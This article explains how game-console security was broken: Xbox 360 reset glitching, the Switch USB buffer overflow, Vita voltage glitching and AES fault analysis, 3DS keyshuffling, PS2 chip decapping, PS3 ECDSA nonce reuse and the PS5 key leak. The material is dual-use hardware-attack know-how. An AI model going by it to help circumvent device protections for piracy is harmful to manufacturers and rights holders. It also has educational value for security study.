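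About one attempt in four succeeded. An unmodified 360 restarts itself five times after a failed start and then gives up, so the chance of success each time the owner switched it on would have been

$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$$

GliGli changed the software in the management controller to make the console restart until the glitch worked. Most older consoles then started within 30 seconds, though it could take a few minutes. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* explains that a low success rate matters little when attempts are fast. A glitch that works once in a hundred tries, at hundreds of tries a second, is more useful to an attacker than one that works once in ten, at three tries a second.

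Microsoft's slimmer 2010 model used the per-device key to encrypt the loader that the hackers wanted to replace. But the cipher was RC4, which had let modchip makers change single bytes on the first Xbox. The hackers guessed that the loader began with the same code as an older loader they could read, and combined that code with the encrypted bytes to get the key stream.

With the key stream, attackers could encrypt their own short program, and the glitch got it past the hash check. The program read out the console's key, which decrypted everything else.

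### Why an update could not remove it

An update can replace the software in flash, but an owner with a soldering iron can put the old software back. On the slim model, Microsoft had split the loader in two. The boot ROM checks the signature on the first half, which then checks the hash of the second. The first half does not check the fuses that mark old versions as withdrawn, so the console will always accept a copy that Microsoft once signed, and the hackers glitched that copy. Microsoft would have needed a new chip to prevent this. Giller (2015), in *Implementing Electrical Glitching Attacks*, also calls the exploit generally unpatchable and traces it to the pins that the chip exposes.

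Microsoft later gave the older consoles a split loader too. This stopped the original version of the attack on them, but the version for the slim model worked instead.

Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* shows that the pulse affects simple arithmetic and copying instructions just before the comparison, leaving zero where their result should be. It does not affect the instruction that compares the two values or the one that acts on the result. Because the boot code used zero to mean "no difference", the processor carried out the comparison correctly on a false number and reported a match. A designer can make this harder by having the code accept only a long, unlikely value as proof of a match, since a fault that wipes a number to zero would then count as a failure.

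The same researcher removed the need for a modchip by having the console's own management controller send the pulse. For years hackers had believed that the slim model lacked the test signal that slowed the older processors, and they had used a weaker method that could take minutes to succeed. Leaked circuit diagrams then showed that the slim model did have the signal, which slowed its processor by a factor of 640. But the controller is much slower than a modchip, and even this slowdown was not enough for a reliable glitch. The researcher therefore also slowed the clock signal that feeds the processor, and with both methods together the controller could glitch it reliably. Slim consoles now usually start at once and older ones within seconds.

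The final revision of the 360 is immune, and Microsoft also disabled the diagnostic and slowing signals on the models it sold. Its engineers later built defences against glitches into the Xbox One.

### The memory nobody checked

*Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, published on icode4.coffee in 2025, describes the first attack that worked on the 360's latest software without added hardware. The attack used memory that Microsoft had encrypted but not checked.

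Anyone who can write to that memory can replace the code in it, but they need data that will decrypt into the code they want. The console made this data for him. Microsoft had given games a way to store their own data in encrypted memory, and a program could write there through one address and read the encrypted result through another. The encryption also mixes in a 10-bit number that changes whenever the console reuses a piece of memory, but a 10-bit number has only

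$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

values. The author therefore loaded the same file again and again until the number came round to the one he had prepared for.

This gave him control of the operating system but not the hypervisor. To get further, he collected about 25 small programs that Microsoft had signed for use in updates and that the hypervisor runs on request. One of them kept its working data in the unchecked memory while decompressing a file. By changing that data at the right moment, he made the program overwrite part of the hypervisor.

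The attack starts from a doctored saved game for *Tony Hawk's American Wasteland*. It succeeds about 35% of the time and can take 20 to 30 minutes, and the owner has to repeat it every time they turn the console on. The author recommends the reset glitch for everyday use. In 2026, hackers released PeerPressure, a software modification that persists after a restart, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modder finishes nine-year Xbox 360 voltage glitch mod with a $4 microcontroller* (2026).

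### The Switch's recovery mode

Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017 with the Tegra X1, a processor that Nvidia already sold for other devices and whose boot ROM Nvidia had written. The console's operating system had ordinary mistakes. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* reports that a program could get unrestricted access to system services by skipping the step in which it was supposed to identify itself, because the system then treated it as one of its own first processes. Nintendo could correct a mistake like that with an update.

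Researchers used a voltage glitch to keep the Switch's boot ROM from locking itself, which let them read its code and look for errors. In April 2018, Katherine Temkin of the hacker group ReSwitched published an error that let owners run their own code on every Switch sold until then. The group fail0verflow, which had attacked the PlayStation 4, separately published the same error that month.

The error was in a recovery mode, which lets a factory or repair shop send the chip a program over USB. The ROM runs the program only if it has a valid signature. But the computer can also request the device's status, and the reply should be two bytes long. The ROM instead copied as many bytes as the computer requested, up to 65,535, into a space too small for them. The extra bytes overwrote the stack, including the address of the code the processor would run next. An attacker could therefore start a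 program before the ROM had checked any signature.

An owner could put the Switch into recovery mode without opening the case, by holding down a button and shorting a contact in the rail where the right-hand controller attaches. A bent paper clip was enough to short the contact.

Nintendo could not repair the consoles it had sold, because small corrections to the chip's boot ROM have to be burned into fuses at the factory. It began correcting new consoles in mid-2018 and moved to a revised chip in 2019. The revised chip no longer had the USB error, but it still had to check whether to accept a loader. In 2020 Team Xecuter, which had also sold modchips for the 360, released one that disturbed the processor's voltage during that check. Hobbyists later wrote free software that does the same with a microcontroller costing a few dollars.

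Nvidia's next chip, the Tegra X2, was also vulnerable. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* describes an attack on it using cheap equipment. The researchers found a hidden loader, meant for the manufacturer's tests, that fuses disable before the chip ships. A voltage glitch switched the loader back on and let them read out the boot ROM and its decryption keys. Carmakers had also used the chip, including in Tesla's driver assistance system. Nvidia confirmed the result and told the researchers that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures, but they did not test this claim.

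### One console at a time

Once the boot code and keys were inside the chip, the check that accepted or rejected a loader became the easiest thing to attack. These attackers attached wires to the circuit board to slow the processor, follow its progress and disturb it during that check. None of them got a secret by intercepting it on the board.

A successful glitch is also less useful to other owners than a stolen key, because it has to succeed in every console each time the owner switches it on. The 16-byte key that Huang recorded worked in every Xbox with the first version of the southbridge. The 360's boot ROM also contains a shared key, which hackers published, but it only decrypts the first loader and cannot sign a new one. The per-device key works in only one console.

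Hackers could still share what they learned, which made each repetition easier. Joshua Kennedy, a Scottish hobbyist, bought a modchip for his 360 in 2017 but gave up on programming it, according to Tom's Hardware. In 2026 he finished the job with a $4 Raspberry Pi Pico and timing files that someone else had prepared for each revision of the console. He still had to open the case and solder.

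## How are keys taken from inside a chip, and how many consoles does one key open?

A key copied from one chip can also be useful to other owners, whereas each owner has to repeat a glitch on their own console. How useful the key is depends on what the manufacturer used it for.

| Secret | Who has it | What it lets a finder do | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-device key | One console | Read, and often rewrite, the data that this console encrypts for itself | One console |
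| Shared decryption key | Every console of a model or revision | Read the software that the manufacturer sends to all of them | Every console with that key |
| Signing key | The manufacturer | Approve new software | Every console that checks with the matching public key |

Owners would gain most from the signing key, but no console contains it. Manufacturers can't keep a shared decryption key out of the consoles, because every buyer of a game gets the same disc and every console must be able to decrypt it.

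What an owner can do with a key also depends on what else the console checks. The first Xbox's boot ROM checked no signature, so anyone with the shared decryption key could make new software that the console would accept. The Xbox 360's per-device key only let an owner choose among Microsoft's own software versions.

### Ahead of the lock on the PlayStation Vita

Sony's PlayStation Vita, a handheld console of the early 2010s, stores its keys in the silicon of its main chip, in numbered slots that no program can read. The chip also contains an encryption unit that only a small security processor can control. Software can have the unit decrypt data with the key in a given slot, but receives only the result. As the console starts, the boot code switches off each slot once it is no longer needed.

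Lu (2019), in *Attacking Hardware AES with DFA*, explains the purpose of this arrangement. Attackers who took control of the console could use it to decrypt files, but only with the slots still switched on. Sony could then release an update that relied on fresh slots, which the attackers would find already locked. The plan worked only if attackers never ran their own code before the slots locked and never extracted the keys themselves.

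Lu had already broken the first condition. In a companion paper, *Injecting Software Vulnerabilities with Voltage Glitching* (2019), he describes how the Vita's boot ROM reads the length of the loader from flash memory and restarts the console if the loader is too long for the space reserved for it. Lu briefly pulled down the chip's supply voltage during this check. A drop in voltage slows the signals in a chip's logic, so a calculation that passes through many stages may not finish before the next clock tick, and the chip then stores a wrong result. Once the glitch had defeated the check, the chip loaded too much data, which overwrote the code it was running with code Lu supplied.

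Lu found the right moment for the glitch by running a script overnight that tried every combination of start time and duration. After a failed check, the Vita's chip waits for a random time before it restarts, so that an attacker can't tell from the delay which check failed. But Lu could watch the connection to the flash memory, where a successful glitch showed up as a request for the first block of the loader. Once he had working settings, the glitch succeeded more than 80% of the time, as long as nobody touched the equipment. The boot ROM erases parts of itself as it runs, so he had to repeat the attack at earlier and earlier points to recover the rest.

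Lu could now use the slots before the boot code locked them. To extract the keys, he glitched the encryption unit while it was running and compared its wrong results with the right ones, a technique called differential fault analysis.

### What a wrong answer gives away

The Vita uses AES, the standard symmetric cipher, which processes data in 16-byte blocks over a series of rounds, 14 for a 256-bit key. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines them with a round key derived from the main key. The last round skips the mixing. All these steps are public, so an attacker lacks only the keys.

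A made-up cipher with eight possible values shows why an error helps. Its final step looks up a secret value $x$ in this public table and combines the answer with a secret key $k$:

| Value looked up, $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table's answer, $S(x)$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

$$c = S(x) \oplus k$$

The attacker runs the same calculation three times and glitches it twice. One glitch flips the lowest bit of $x$ and the other flips the middle bit. The attacker sees only the last column.

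| Run | $x$ | $S(x)$ | Output $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Lowest bit flipped | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Middle bit flipped | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Combining two outputs cancels the key, because both contain it:

$$c \oplus c' = S(x) \oplus S(x')$$

The correct output and the first faulty one give $5 \oplus 6 = 3$. Among pairs of values that differ only in the lowest bit, the table's entries differ by 1 for 0 and 1, 7 for 2 and 3, 3 for 4 and 5, and 5 for 6 and 7, so $x$ must be 4 or 5. The correct output and the other faulty one give $5 \oplus 1 = 4$. Among pairs that differ only in the middle bit, only 5 and 7 produce that difference, so $x$ must be 5, the only value on both lists. The key is the correct output XORed with the table's entry for $x$, which is $5 \oplus S(5) = 5 \oplus 6 = 3$.

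The survey *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) reports that two one-bit faults in the last round of AES reveal one byte of the round key. An attacker working byte by byte would therefore need 32 faults to recover all 16 bytes.

An error made a little earlier reveals more. If one byte goes wrong just before the last mixing step, the mixing spreads the error to four bytes in fixed proportions:

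$$
\begin{aligned}
s(x_0 \oplus 2\varepsilon) &= s(x_0) \oplus \delta_0\\
s(x_1 \oplus \varepsilon) &= s(x_1) \oplus \delta_1\\
s(x_2 \oplus \varepsilon) &= s(x_2) \oplus \delta_2\\
s(x_3 \oplus 3\varepsilon) &= s(x_3) \oplus \delta_3
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $s$ is the AES table, $x_0$ to $x_3$ are the secret bytes about to enter it, $\varepsilon$ is the error and the $\delta$ values are the differences the attacker observes. The multiplications follow AES's rules for bytes. The attacker no longer has to know the error. Few combinations of $x$ and $\varepsilon$ satisfy all four equations, and each further fault rules out more of them, because the error changes while the $x$ values stay the same.

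Lu used a refinement by the cryptographers Piret and Quisquater, in which the error strikes one round earlier still and spreads to all 16 bytes. One correct output and two faulty ones then give a complete round key. A round key has 128 bits and the Vita's main keys have 256, so Lu needed two of them. Once he had the last round key he could undo the last round of every output and apply the same method to the round before. The minimum for one of the Vita's keys is therefore

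$$1 \text{ correct} + 2 \text{ faulty} + 2 \text{ faulty} = 5 \text{ outputs}$$

Lu had first tried a side-channel attack, recording the chip's power use to try to recover the keys. He gave up after a couple of months without results. He believed the signal was too weak to measure accurately because the encryption unit used very little power and memory transfers dominated the recordings. He gives no figure for how many recordings such an attack would need. He used the ones he made only to find out when the encryption took place.

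### From five outputs to 278 keys

In practice Lu needed more outputs than the minimum. A fault is useful only if it corrupts a single byte at the right point, and an attacker who doesn't know the key can't tell from the output whether it did. Lu's answer was to collect many outputs and try every pair, since an unsuitable pair usually leads to no solution. A hundred outputs make

$$\frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 4{,}950$$

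pairs, which a computer tests quickly.

Some keys still couldn't be recovered after hours of glitching, because a few of the chip's circuits were slower than others and the same bits went wrong every time. Lu proved that errors common to all the outputs don't matter, because they shift the unknown values by a fixed amount and leave the form of the equations unchanged. An output that contains only those errors can therefore be used in place of the correct one. Lu didn't know which output that was, so he tried every possible group of three.

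Thirty of the keys had another layer of protection. Sony had designed the encryption unit so that it never handed over a result made with one of these master keys and wrote it into another slot instead. David Morgan, another hacker, had found that the unit did not clear its last result. When it received fewer than 16 bytes to encrypt, it filled the gap with leftovers from the previous job. This let Lu work out the hidden result four bytes at a time, which took at most

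$$4 \times 2^{32} = 2^{34} \approx 17 \text{ billion}$$

guesses, where guessing all 16 bytes at once would have taken up to $2^{128}$. A rented server with 72 processor cores needed about 15 seconds for each result. The timing attack on the Xbox 360 had gained its advantage in the same way, by testing a long secret in short pieces.

Lu recovered 278 keys. The glitching tool and a measuring probe cost about $300, and the rented computing about $10. Including an oscilloscope and spare Vita motherboards, he spent less than $1,000. He did not extract the keys in two slots, which each Vita uses to encrypt its own storage. The console locked those slots before his code could run. He thought he could have reached the keys with more work but saw no point, since they differ from console to console.

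Some of the 278 keys were unique to Lu's Vita, and another owner would have had to remove parts from their own circuit board, cut a track and repeat the whole procedure to get the equivalents. Others were the same in every Vita, so Lu's copies worked for everyone. Sony's plan to recover through an update also no longer worked, because switching to fresh key slots doesn't help once attackers have the keys in them. All 278 were AES keys, though, so they couldn't be used to produce Sony's public-key signatures.

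Lu worked only on the circuit board and never opened the chip, yet he extracted secrets that had never left it. A designer who wants to keep keys inside a chip therefore also has to stop it from releasing wrong results. One way is to do each encryption twice and release the result only if both answers agree, which makes the chip somewhat slower or larger. An attacker then has to cause exactly the same error twice.

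### The 3DS's extra lock

Nintendo's New 3DS shows how a per-device key can fail to protect a shared one. When Nintendo released this faster version of its 3DS handheld in 2014, it added a layer of encryption to the security processor's software. *Keyshuffling Attack for Persistent Early Code Execution* (McClintic, Maloney and colleagues, 2018) describes how this layer made an attack possible.

On the New 3DS, the package that Nintendo signs contains a small loader and the security processor's software in encrypted form. The boot ROM checks the signature and starts the loader, which then

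1. computes a hash of a secret number that is different in every console;
2. uses the hash as a key to decrypt a block of other keys, which it reads from flash memory;
3. locks the secret number until the next restart;
4. decrypts the software with one of the keys from the block;
5. jumps to the software.

The keys in the block are the same in every New 3DS, but each console encrypts them differently, so an encrypted block copied from one console won't work on another.

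In the first version of the loader, Nintendo forgot to clear one of these keys from the encryption hardware, so attackers who took over the console later could still use it. An update replaced it with another key from the block and cleared that one properly, but the new loader never checked whether the replacement key was correct.

Nintendo had also encrypted the block in AES's simplest mode, ECB, which encrypts every 16 bytes separately. Each key is 16 bytes long, so an attacker can copy one encrypted key over another to change which key the loader uses, without being able to read either. McClintic and colleagues call this keyshuffling.

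A wrong key turns the software into the same nonsense every time, and the processor tries to run it. The block has room for 32 keys, which leaves 31 wrong ones for each version of the software. On this type of processor, about one random instruction in 128 is a jump that the processor always follows, so the attackers could expect a wrong key to put such a jump at the start in about one of every four versions. They tried every key on every version and found one combination whose jump led to a part of memory that they could fill beforehand. The 3DS does not clear its memory when it restarts, so a program they had left there was still in place when the processor jumped to it.

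The attackers already knew how to take over the security processor after the console had started, but by then its secrets were out of reach. Keyshuffling let them take it over earlier. The loader had locked the secret number by that point, but its hash was still in the hashing hardware. Nintendo relied on the security processor's software to clear the hash, but that software never ran, and the attackers' program copied the hash.

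Nintendo's signature check did not prevent this because it covered the encrypted software, which the attackers left unchanged, but not the keys. The first Xbox similarly left its table of start-up commands unprotected. An authentication tag on the block of keys would have exposed the swap. Even after the swap, clearing the hash before the jump would have kept it secret.

With the hash, attackers could decrypt the block, read the shared keys in it and put in any key they liked. They used this to run their own code every time the console started. The 3DS stores two copies of its system software in case one becomes corrupted. If the first copy fails the signature check, the boot ROM loads the second on top of it without clearing the memory. The attackers installed a large old version as the first copy, with their program attached to the end, and a smaller version as the second. The first copy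 failed the check, and the second passed but was too short to overwrite the program. A key they chose then made the second copy decrypt to an instruction that jumped to the program.

The per-device key limited what one hacker could do for others, because each owner had to extract their own console's hash. But the shared keys were the same and in the same order on every New 3DS, so a combination that worked on one would work on the next, and owners could follow the same steps. McClintic and colleagues note that only Nintendo has the signing key, but the attack did not require it.

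They conclude that the added layer provided no extra security and compromised a boot chain that people had considered secure. Their criticism of the layer seems fair, but they seem to overstate the security of the rest of the chain, because the boot ROM underneath already had the signature-reading flaws that Scire and colleagues exploited.

### Opening the PlayStation 2's chip

The Vita and 3DS attacks left the chip in its package. A Canadian hobbyist known as DiscoStarslayer instead took the chip out of its package when he attacked the MechaCon, a security chip in Sony's PlayStation 2 that runs the disc drive and decrypts protected memory cards and some programs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Original Sony PlayStation 2 security chip ‘broken wide open’ after 26 years*, he announced on 13 September 2026 that he had read out the chip's software after four years of work.

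HotHardware's *Modder Finally Defeats Sony's Legendary 26-Year-Old PS2 Security Chip* reports that DiscoStarslayer dissolved the chip's epoxy package with concentrated acid to expose the silicon, then made an optical copy of its contents. HotHardware assumes he did this by photographing the chip through a microscope. Some chips store their software as a physical pattern set during manufacture, and a sharp enough image shows which bits are ones and which are zeros.

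The copy contained errors, and DiscoStarslayer called it "dirty", but a collaborator, Libby, could read enough of it to find a bug in the program. Exploiting the bug bypassed the chip's read protection and made the chip output an exact copy of its own software, so they never had to reconstruct every bit from photographs.

Attacking the silicon is cheaper than it looks when a rough reading is enough. Huang rejected the idea in 2002 because a complete and reliable reading of the first Xbox's southbridge would have cost about $10,000. The MechaCon's attackers needed only a rough reading, because they used it to find a way to make a working chip output the rest.

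Reading one chip this way reveals the code used in many consoles. According to playstationdev.wiki, an enthusiast-run reference, the software of the early MechaCon chips is fixed inside them and differs by region, so every console with the same version of the chip contains the same code. In later PlayStation 2 consoles, Sony gave the chip identical software worldwide and put the regional settings in rewritable memory. By 2024, hobbyists had read the later version but not the early one.

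Few people had a reason to spend four years on the chip, so the 26 years are not a measure of how strong it was. HotHardware notes that hackers had long since bypassed the security of later PlayStation 2 models with software exploits, and Huang had mentioned modchips for the console in 2002. Those who wanted the code needed it for repairs, emulators that reproduce the console exactly, and preserving arcade machines that Namco and Konami built on the same hardware.

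### A signing key from two signatures

In 2010 the hacker group fail0verflow showed how to calculate Sony's secret signing key for PlayStation 3 software, the most valuable key in this record. *Hackers Have Allegedly Leaked Sony PS5 ROM Keys* (Law, 2026) reports that Sony had mistakenly used the same random numbers for signing.

The PlayStation 3 checked signatures with ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves. The RSA signatures on the Xbox and the 3DS need only a hash and the signing key, but ECDSA also needs a secret number $k$, which the signer must choose afresh each time. From $k$, the signer computes a public number $r$, and nobody has a practical way of working back from $r$ to $k$. The signer then takes the hash $z$ of the software and the signing key $d$ and computes

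$$s \equiv \frac{z + r d}{k} \pmod{n}$$

where $n$ is a public number. The signature consists of $r$ and $s$. An outsider who knows $r$, $s$ and $z$ has one equation with two unknowns, $k$ and $d$, and can't solve it.

If the signer uses the same $k$ for two pieces of software, $r$ comes out the same both times, so anyone comparing the signatures can see the mistake. There are now two equations:

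$$s_1 k \equiv z_1 + r d \pmod{n}$$

$$s_2 k \equiv z_2 + r d \pmod{n}$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $d$ and leaves

$$k \equiv \frac{z_1 - z_2}{s_1 - s_2} \pmod{n}$$

Putting $k$ back into the first equation gives the signing key:

$$d \equiv \frac{s_1 k - z_1}{r} \pmod{n}$$

Small invented numbers show that this takes no effort. Let $n = 101$, so that only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts. Two signatures share $r = 40$. The first has $z_1 = 12$ and $s_1 = 61$, and the second has $z_2 = 57$ and $s_2 = 53$. Then

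$$z_1 - z_2 = -45 \equiv 56, \qquad s_1 - s_2 = 8, \qquad k = \frac{56}{8} = 7$$

To find the key, $61 \times 7 - 12 = 415$, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 101. Dividing 11 by 40 here means finding the number whose product with 40 also leaves 11. That gives $d = 23$, since $40 \times 23 = 920 = 9 \times 101 + 11$. This key also fits the second signature, because $53 \times 7 = 371$ and $57 + 40 \times 23 = 977$ both leave a remainder of 68.

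The real numbers are dozens of digits long, but a computer does the same sums in an instant. Nobody opened a chip for this, because the calculation uses only signatures that Sony had distributed and the software they belonged to. An attacker must be able to read both, which requires a decryption key if the manufacturer has encrypted them. A shared decryption key that seems to allow only reading can therefore also lead to the signing key if the manufacturer has made a mistake in its signatures.

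The signing key worked on every console without soldering, whereas Hotz's pulse on the memory bus, earlier the same year, had to succeed on each one. According to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*, Sony's mistake let PlayStation 3 users install homebrew and opened the way to copied games and cheating. Sony could start signing with a new key, but a console that stopped accepting the old one would also reject every genuine game already sold, unless Sony gave it a list of those games. A signer can avoid the mistake by drawing $k$ from a good random number generator every time, or by calculating it from the signing key and the hash, so that different software always gets a different $k$.

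In September, MPAK (2026) reported in *PlayStation 3 держалась 20 лет, но всё же пала* that hackers had obtained a security key from the PlayStation 3 thanks to a peculiarity of its Cell processor. According to the Russian headline, the console held out for 20 years before it fell, which is hard to square with the 2010 calculation from two signatures that had already let owners approve software. A decryption key would add only the ability to read more of that software.

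### What leaked from the PlayStation 5

Late on 31 December 2025, people in the PlayStation hacking community began discussing data said to contain the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys, according to IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak*. Maruccia's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys may be out in the wild* attributes the news to two hackers. One reportedly posted information about the keys on X, which quickly removed it, and the other then backed up the claim. The keys kept circulating on a wiki for PlayStation 5 developers and on 4chan.

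Much of the coverage, by Maruccia, Law and Tom's Hardware, relies on one blog post, The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), which describes the keys as "allegedly" in the data. Tom's Hardware says its account assumes the keys are valid, and it reports that Sony had made no statement. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Maruccia explains how anyone got the keys. The reports establish only that somebody published data and that well-known hackers took it to be genuine.

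If they were right, Sony cannot withdraw the keys. The keys are part of the processor, so an update can't change them, and Sony could put new keys only in chips it has yet to make. Tom's Hardware mentions a recall as the alternative but calls it unlikely. More than 60 million consoles are already in homes, according to Génération-NT's *Sécurité PS5*.

The reports disagree about what the keys allow. OpenNET's *Утечка BootROM-ключей Sony Playstation 5* claims that hackers can use them to build a modified loader that the console will accept, and Law also writes of hackers changing the loader. Tom's Hardware claims only that a hacker with valid keys could decrypt the official loader and study it as a starting point for finding weaknesses.

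The reports cause some of the confusion by describing the keys as both decrypting the loader and checking its signature. Different keys normally do these two jobs, and neither can sign a new loader. OpenNET itself says that the boot ROM checks the loader's digital signature. If so, a changed loader would fail the check, even if it came from someone with the leaked keys. The larger claim would hold only if Sony had used one symmetric key to both decrypt and approve the loader, as Microsoft did in 2001, or had made a mistake in the check. None of these reports shows that Sony did either.

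OpenNET and Génération-NT agree that the keys are not enough, because an owner still needs a way to get code onto the console. Within hours, on 1 January 2026, a hacker known as Gezine revealed a way that did not depend on the keys, using a flaw in the disc game *Star Wars: Racer Revenge*. According to OpenNET, the game dates from 2002 and runs in a PlayStation 2 emulator. An altered saved game overflows a memory buffer and lets the attacker run code outside the emulator on consoles with system software version 12.00. Génération-NT reports that only 8,500 copies of the disc existed and that their price rose within hours from a few tens of dollars to more than $400.

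Saved games had already opened the first Xbox and the Wii in the same way. A flaw like this depends on the version of the system software, whereas the keys stay the same for the life of the chip. IBTimes UK expected the published keys to shorten the wait for more advanced exploits considerably. That may yet prove right, because someone who can read a loader is more likely to find a mistake in it. Sony could still fix such a mistake with an update if it is in code that the company can replace.

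Almost ten months later, hackers were still looking for new flaws in each release. Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, reported on 20 October that a video showed an apparent exploit of the operating system's core on the newest firmware. Antipov (2026), in *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель*, wrote the same day that this firmware had lasted less than three weeks, but that it was too early to extract protected game files.

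## Why did the Xbox One last twelve years, and how was it broken?

Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013, and for about twelve years nobody publicly got past its boot code. According to OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”*, Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating system security, called it "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced". Tony Chen, one of the engineers who worked on its security, explained the design in two talks in 2019. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), Chen said that owners had modified every earlier console to play copied games, but that nobody had done this to the Xbox One or the PlayStation 4 in nearly six years. In early 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed an attack called Bliss on the first Xbox One's boot ROM at RE//verse, a reverse engineering conference.

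### Ten games, or $600

Chen's team had to treat the console's owner as the attacker, whereas someone securing a PC can usually trust its owner. According to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1*, the firmware company 3mdeb's account of one of the talks, the designers trusted only the console's main chip. An owner can replace anything outside that chip with a device that imitates the original, as fail0verflow did with the PlayStation 4's southbridge. The designers assumed that attackers had a wire on every pin and could change whatever arrived from the flash memory, hard disk, disc drive or main memory. The main chip therefore decrypts a game as it loads, then encrypts it again under a different key before storing it in main memory.

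Microsoft did not plan for attacks on the silicon because they were expensive. The chip used a 28-nanometre process, compared with about 150 nanometres for the southbridge of the first Xbox, and the tools for working on such small features cost thousands of dollars. Microsoft wanted modifying a console to cost more than ten games, or about $600, which would leave owners little reason to do it instead of buying the games.

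Some attackers worked on the silicon anyway. 3mdeb reports that Chen also described a group that bought several Xboxes, of a model it does not name, stripped a chip layer by layer and worked out where to drill to disable its protection. A participant in crtasm's discussion thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* recalls that one way to play copied games on the Xbox 360 was to drill into a chip to a precise depth, which may be the same attack. If so, one group paid for the laboratory work and other owners needed only a drill. If mapping a chip cost $100,000 and 10,000 owners used the result, each owner's share would be $10, far below the target.

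To exclude such attacks safely, Microsoft also had to make sure that a secret from one chip was of little use in another. The console's keys only partly ensured this.

### The processor that starts first

Like the Wii, the 3DS and the Vita, the Xbox One has a small security processor that holds keys and checks software. Microsoft developed it with the chip maker AMD. It sits on the main chip and reads the next pieces of boot code, decrypts them and puts them in memory before it lets the processor that runs games start.

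On the Xbox 360, the hypervisor and the operating system ran on the same processor that held the keys. *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, hobbyists' notes on the Xbox One by Emily, Torus and tuxuser, describes keys that only code running on the security processor can use. They inferred this from the software that communicates with that processor. To open a game, the main system appears to send the security processor the header of the game's file. The security processor decrypts the game's key and sends it back, and the main system does the rest. An attacker who controlled the main system could therefore learn the keys of individual games, but not the key that protects them all.

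*Bootloaders*, by Emily and tuxuser, lists the stages of the start-up in order. The security processor runs its boot ROM, then two more pieces of its own code from flash memory. A loader then prepares the rest of the console, and a final stage starts the hypervisor and the operating system. Each stage can use only the keys it needs, and those keys disappear before the next stage begins. According to 3mdeb, one "global key", which decrypts the first loader, is available only while the boot ROM is running.

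The design also limits how long an attack lasts. The console keeps its operating system files separate from the areas that software can write to, checks them every time it starts, and replaces them as a whole when it updates. Someone who takes over a running console therefore loses control when it restarts, unless they can repeat the attack.

### Keys that change with the software

On the first Xbox, the key that Huang recorded opened every version of the system software until Microsoft changed the chip. The Xbox One ties its keys to the software that uses them. According to the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), this "morphing key tree" prevents an attacker who exploits one version from using that exploit to decrypt or run later updates and games.

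The abstract doesn't give the formula, but a simple scheme shows how such a tree can work. As the console starts, the security processor records a hash of each stage. Suppose that it also computes the key for that stage from the previous key and the hash:

$$K_{\text{next}} = H(K, m)$$

Here $K$ is the current stage's key, $m$ is the hash of the next stage's software, and $H$ is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The values below are invented.

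| Loader | Its hash, $m$ | Key it receives, $K_{\text{next}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 3A | D1 |
| Version 7, with one byte changed by an attacker | 90 | 0B |
| Version 8 | 5C | 46 |

An attacker who uses a bug to take over version 7 while it runs learns D1, which decrypts whatever Microsoft encrypted for version 7. To get 46, the attacker would need $K$, which the previous stage has already erased and which nobody can work out from D1. Changing the loader in flash memory also fails, because the changed loader receives 0B, which decrypts the next stage to nonsense even if the attacker has got past the signature check. Microsoft knows $K$, so it can work out the key for version 8 in advance and encrypt the update with it.

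An owner could still refuse updates and keep version 7, but could not open games that need a later version. An owner who has updated to version 8 cannot go back, because the console burns fuses to mark old versions as withdrawn, as the Xbox 360 did.

The value of a mistake therefore depends on where it is.

| Where the attacker gets in | What the attacker controls | Microsoft's remedy |
|---|---|---|
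| A game or app | The part of the system that runs it | An update |
| The operating system or hypervisor | That version, until the next restart | An update with new keys |
| A loader in flash memory | That version, from an early stage | A new loader, and a fuse to bar the old one |
| The boot ROM | Every version, past and future | A new chip |

Attackers had tested the upper rows of this table before 2026. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) covers an exploit called Collateral Damage and another that used a scripting feature of the game *Warhammer: Vermintide 2*. The second did not depend on the console's software version, because the weakness was in the game. Hobbyists used these exploits to copy decrypted games off the console, with mixed results.

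The games therefore stayed secret for less than twelve years. But a programmer who worked on Collateral Damage wrote in crtasm's thread that he did not consider it a proper hack of the console, because it never reached the host system, the most privileged part of the software. The isolation between the parts mostly worked, but decrypted games had been left within reach of the part that Collateral Damage did control, which the programmer had not expected.

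### A boot ROM built to be glitched

Microsoft could withdraw any other software and change its keys, but it could not change the boot ROM, which was fixed in silicon. According to The CyberSec Guru, Chen said that a bug there was the only software mistake from which Microsoft could not recover. The CyberSec Guru's long summary is the main source for many details of Gaasedelen's talk.

The engineers kept the ROM small and reviewed it heavily. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives its size as about 64 kilobytes, of which about 19 are code. The ROM reads little from outside and runs straight through once, which leaves few places for a mistake like the one in the Switch's recovery mode. Nobody has reported a software bug in it.

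Microsoft also expected people to glitch the Xbox One. Hackers had broken the 360 by sending a pulse to its reset pin, slowing its clock and using diagnostic codes to time the pulse. Microsoft gave the Xbox One no reset pin that an attacker can use and no way to slow the clock. The ROM can still produce diagnostic codes, but Microsoft burned fuses to disable them. Redundant bits in the silicon also make it possible to detect when the processor has misread an instruction.

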